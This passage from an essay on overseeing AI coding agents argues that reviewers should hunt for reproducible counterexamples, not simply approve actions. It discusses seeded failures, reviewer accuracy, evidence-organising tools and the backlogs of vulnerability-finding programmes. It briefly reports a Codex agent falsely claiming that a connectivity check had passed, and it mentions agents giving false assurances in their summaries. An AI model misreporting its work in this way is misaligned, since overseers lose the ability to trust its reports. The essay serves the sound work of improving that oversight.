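Suppose the coding agent has finished tidying the build script. Its change touches 60 lines, including the command that empties the build folder. Normally a colleague would read the 60 lines and click "Approve". To turn this into a counterexample hunt, the developer could write a brief:

| Part of the brief | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim to refute | On the team's Linux and macOS machines, the new script deletes nothing outside the build folder and builds the same program as the old one |
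| Kinds of failure | An empty or misspelt variable; a build folder that is really a link to a shared folder; two builds running at once; anything else |
| Witness | The starting files and settings, a command, and its output, which a second person can reproduce in five minutes |
| Searchers | A colleague who knows the shell, and an AI model from a different company than the agent's |
| Reward | Normal pay for the time, plus a bonus for each reproduced failure that grows with the harm it could do |
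| Seeded failures | One planted failure in every 20 changes |
| Search budget | 40 minutes |
| Who decides if they find nothing | The developer who maintains the script |

Unlike "the change looks good", the claim in the brief can be refuted, and a single run is enough to do it. Writing the claim down also shows what it leaves out. For example, searchers working from this brief have no reason to report that the script has become hard to read.

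Searchers know where to look because they have the list of failures, which probably explains part of the gain when researchers asked code reviewers to look for security flaws. Searchers need to reserve part of the 40 minutes for "anything else", because people who work from a list tend to underestimate what it omits.

The searchers didn't write the change, so they aren't defending their own idea. They should start without the agent's summary of its work, since false assurances make AI reviewers miss flaws. They need a disposable copy of the machine, because the surest way to show that a script deletes the wrong folder is to run it.

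Seeding failures is risky because a planted fault could reach the real product. The team needs an automatic check that blocks any change that still contains a planted fault.

The 40 minutes come from comparing the time spent searching with the time lost to a missed flaw. Suppose that 10% of changes have a flaw, that ten minutes of searching has a 30% chance of finding an existing flaw, and that a missed flaw takes up 20 hours of the team's time. The first ten minutes then save an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 hours, or 36 minutes. Each ten minutes that turns up nothing makes a flaw less likely, so the next ten save less. After 40 minutes, the chance of a flaw is 2.6%, and another ten minutes would save only about nine. If a missed flaw took up 200 hours instead of 20, the search should last 110 minutes in total. In practice the 30% would fall over time, because searchers find the easy flaws first.

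If the searchers find nothing, the developer still has to decide whether to approve the new script. But she knows which cases they tried and how many seeded failures they usually catch. She can also choose an option between approval and rejection, such as running the script on one machine for a week with backups.

### Ten thousand actions, ten of them dangerous

An invented example shows what such a redesign might gain and cost. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous, and three groups of people review all of them:

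- **Approvers** refuse 20% of the dangerous actions and 3% of the harmless ones.
- **Hunters who needn't prove anything** report 60% of the dangerous actions and 20% of the harmless ones.
- **Hunters who must show a witness** have the same suspicions, but can demonstrate only two thirds of the real failures. One in 200 of their mistaken suspicions also survives, for instance because the test copy differs from the real machine.

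| | Approvers | Hunters, no witness | Hunters, witness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| False alarms | 300 | 1,998 | 10 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 0.7% | 0.3% | 29% |

Without a witness, the search catches three times as many dangerous actions as approval does, but only six of its 2,004 reports are real finds. At five minutes a report, the developer would need 167 hours to read them all. She would probably start skimming long before she finished, like any approver who almost never sees a real failure.

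These hunters are also hardly better than the approvers at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Under the standard model, the two kinds of action are about one standard deviation apart for both groups, so the hunters catch more almost entirely because they report on weaker evidence. The witness requirement makes the hunt more accurate because it adds a test that the other two designs lack.

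The requirement also rules out two of the six finds, and it could easily rule out more. If the hunters could demonstrate only a quarter of the real failures they suspected, they would catch 1.5 dangerous actions on average, fewer than the approvers. The developer could also review unproven suspicions, but in this example those include two real failures and 1,988 false alarms, so she would need a good way to rank them.

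Hunting also takes far longer. If an approval takes ten seconds, the approvers need 28 hours for all 10,000 actions. If hunters spend two minutes on each action and ten minutes testing each suspicion, they need 667 hours, 24 times as long. A team would have to give most of that work to machines or hunt only where the stakes are high.

Guidance on agents from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that people make decisions at defined points in a long task, because they can't approve every action. These points depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The guidance cites a Singaporean government framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.

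Suppose such triggers pick out 500 of the 10,000 actions, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. Hunters who must show a witness would catch about three of the eight and raise at most one or two false alarms. They would need 34 hours, not much more than the approvers took to review all 10,000 actions. But if approvers also had 34 hours for the same 500 actions, they could spend four minutes on each and might catch three as well.

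The Singapore guidance specifies when to involve a person, but not what to ask them. It also suggests relaxing the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is risky if the evidence of reliability is that people approved the agent's actions, because reviewers may have missed its failures. The share of deliberately planted failures that reviewers catch would show how far to trust their approvals.

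### Failures that no test run can show

Some failures can't be shown with a short piece of evidence. An agent may choose a database design that works now but will be too slow when the company has ten times as many customers. It may competently rewrite a part of the program that nobody wanted changed. Or it may leave something out, and an omission is hard to point to.

Searchers can turn some of these failures into test cases. They can fill the database with invented customers and time how long it takes to respond. If the request said to keep logs for 90 days and the agent forgot, they can set the clock forward and show that a log disappears after 30 days. Nobody can run a test for poor judgement, so the searcher has to offer weaker proof, such as a specific decision the agent made and evidence that someone should check it.

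Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can supply that. They built three sets of 100 examples from software projects and coding sessions:

- In the first set, they deleted a few requirements from a project's documentation. The model had to work out which behaviour of the code the documents no longer settled.
- In the second, they planted five changes in each project that its existing tests didn't notice. One such change would be scoring answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match. The model had to find the changes and give the smallest input that would reveal each one.
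- The third set used real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model had to identify the decision that the user should check and cite the evidence for it.

The second set is close to a search for counterexamples in which the failures were planted. The third set doesn't require a failing input, so it can include errors of judgement.

Sun and colleagues also developed a tool that organises the evidence before the model reads it. For a coding session, an ordinary program groups what the user asked, what the agent did and what came back, and sorts these groups by task. Each piece keeps a reference to its source so a person can look it up. With the raw session log, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions in the third set. With the organised evidence, every model did better, and the range rose to between 37%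 and 61%.

In a separate test, three models judged whether examples contained anything the user should hear about, and half of the examples did. The tool raised the share of real cases they flagged in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. But even with the tool, the models raised false alarms on 12% to 84% of the examples with nothing to report. The model with the lowest rate flagged 76% of the real cases. If it did equally well on 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, it would flag about eight of the dangerous ones and raise about 1,200 false alarms.

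Sun and colleagues also built the tool into OpenAI's agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on publicly documented problems. In one, the agent had to check that its program could reach an outside service. Without the tool, it reported that the check had passed. With the tool, it told the user that the program had only reused a stored response and that the connection remained untested. In all five tasks, the agent revealed the problem only with the tool. Each task was run just once with the tool and once without, so the results don't show how often the tool helps. Sun and colleagues also didn't measure whether people make better decisions with this evidence, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

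### Will people recognise the flaw when they see it?

A witness doesn't help someone who can't tell what it shows. The online post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the common assumption that checking something is easier than making it. Its example is that anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts.

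The example is correct, but a programmer who wants others to check her work can write a program that obviously halts. Similarly, if an agent wrote a change whose safety nobody could judge, a team could reject it for that reason and ask for a simpler one.

In the discussion of the post, one participant asked for a more practical example of a security flaw that people struggle to verify even after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries in a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. Someone replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little, and cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a hole in another's case. Someone else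 objected that juries may also go wrong because courts explain the rules badly or jurors ignore them.

For software, the first participant also had a stronger argument. If people dispute whether a flaw is real, whoever found it can carry out the attack, which will work whether or not anyone follows the reasoning. But this doesn't help with judging a legal opinion or working out which branches a user wanted deleted.

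People can overlook a failure even when shown a working demonstration of it, as occasionally happened in *Looks Fine to Me*. A witness should therefore show the expected result next to the actual one, so that the checker only has to see that they differ.

### Trivial finds and shared blind spots

Paying people to find failures also encourages them to report things that hardly matter or aren't failures. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'".

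Stenberg (2026), the project's founder, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless AI-generated reports had stopped being a problem by April. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had returned to about 15–16%, at least as high as before AI tools became common. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools were improving at the same time. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so many people evidently search without being paid.

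By October, the better reports had overloaded the project's key maintainers, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). Over the last few years, the maintainers had been able to tell quickly that more than 90% of reports fell below the two highest severity levels. The project now asks people to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them.

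A team that hunts for failures in its own agent's work can limit trivial finds by paying only for failures that someone has reproduced, and paying more for serious ones. Someone other than the finder should judge how serious each failure is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, mentions an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of vulnerabilities as high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly.

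Rewards can't make searchers find a failure that none of them can think of. If the agent and the searcher run on the same model, the searcher may well share the misunderstanding that caused the failure. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that using several agents together brings correlated failures. They recommend comparing the system's actual state with what the user asked for, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. Having a person, a model from another company and a fuzzer all search should also help, since they tend to miss different things. The seeds should come from someone other than the searchers, or they will test only for failures that the searchers already know.

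### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A successful search can also produce more work than anyone can handle. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models so that they can find vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers and keeps a public ledger of them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. On 2 November the 7,349 entries had the following status:

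| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another entry | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger puts the figure at 12% (629 of 5,087). Cornelißen explains that the 629 include every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 include only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Most of the reported flaws were still open by either count.

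The gap between findings and fixes is growing. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's models produced 11,813 more findings, but the ledger gained only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. Anthropic notes that patches take a long time to create, so some of the recent reports may still lead to fixes.

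Many findings haven't reached the maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

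Anthropic has also sent thousands of reports straight to maintainers without this outside check, some because the maintainers asked for everything. This saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the curl project rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine.

This backlog consists of flaws in software that people already use. A developer reviewing an agent's proposed change is in a better position, because she can keep the change out until the agent has repaired it. If the failure is in a command, she can refuse to run it. Searching before approval therefore causes delays rather than a backlog of flaws in use. The delays can add up, though, because every repair is a new change that needs its own search, and a team with a deadline will be tempted to skip that search.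 The search budget should include time for repairs.

### The experiment that would settle it

To find out whether asking for failures helps people catch more of them, researchers would have to give similar people the same actions and change only the question. They could build on Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Each participant would supervise an agent through 50 actions, one of them dangerous, and the researchers would assign people at random to one of four groups:

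| | No list of failures | List of kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **"May this action run?"** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **"Find a way this action does serious harm, or say that you found none."** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The list is meant to separate the effect of the question from that of a hint. Everyone would have the same disposable machine for trying out commands, the same information about how common dangerous actions are, and the same rewards and penalties. A fifth group could get the hunters' question and also have to show a witness. Some of the dangerous actions should be ones that no test can expose, so that the experiment also measures what a hunt misses.

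The researchers would count false alarms as well as hits, and record how long people took. People asked to search for failures will probably take longer, so half of each group should have a fixed time limit.

Such an experiment needs many people, because each one meets only a single dangerous action. If approvers catch 14% of these actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and hunters catch 28%, the researchers need about 130 people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If hunters catch only 20%, they need about 610 per group. False alarms are much easier to measure, since 130 people would make 6,370 judgements of harmless actions.

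A few earlier experiments come close to this design. Taylor and colleagues varied the instructions for the same displays, but only in visual searches. Jin and Chen varied the prompt for the same programs, but tested AI models instead of people. Braz and colleagues tested human code reviewers, but gave them a hint along with the request. None of the experiments described so far on people supervising AI agents changed only the question, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment.
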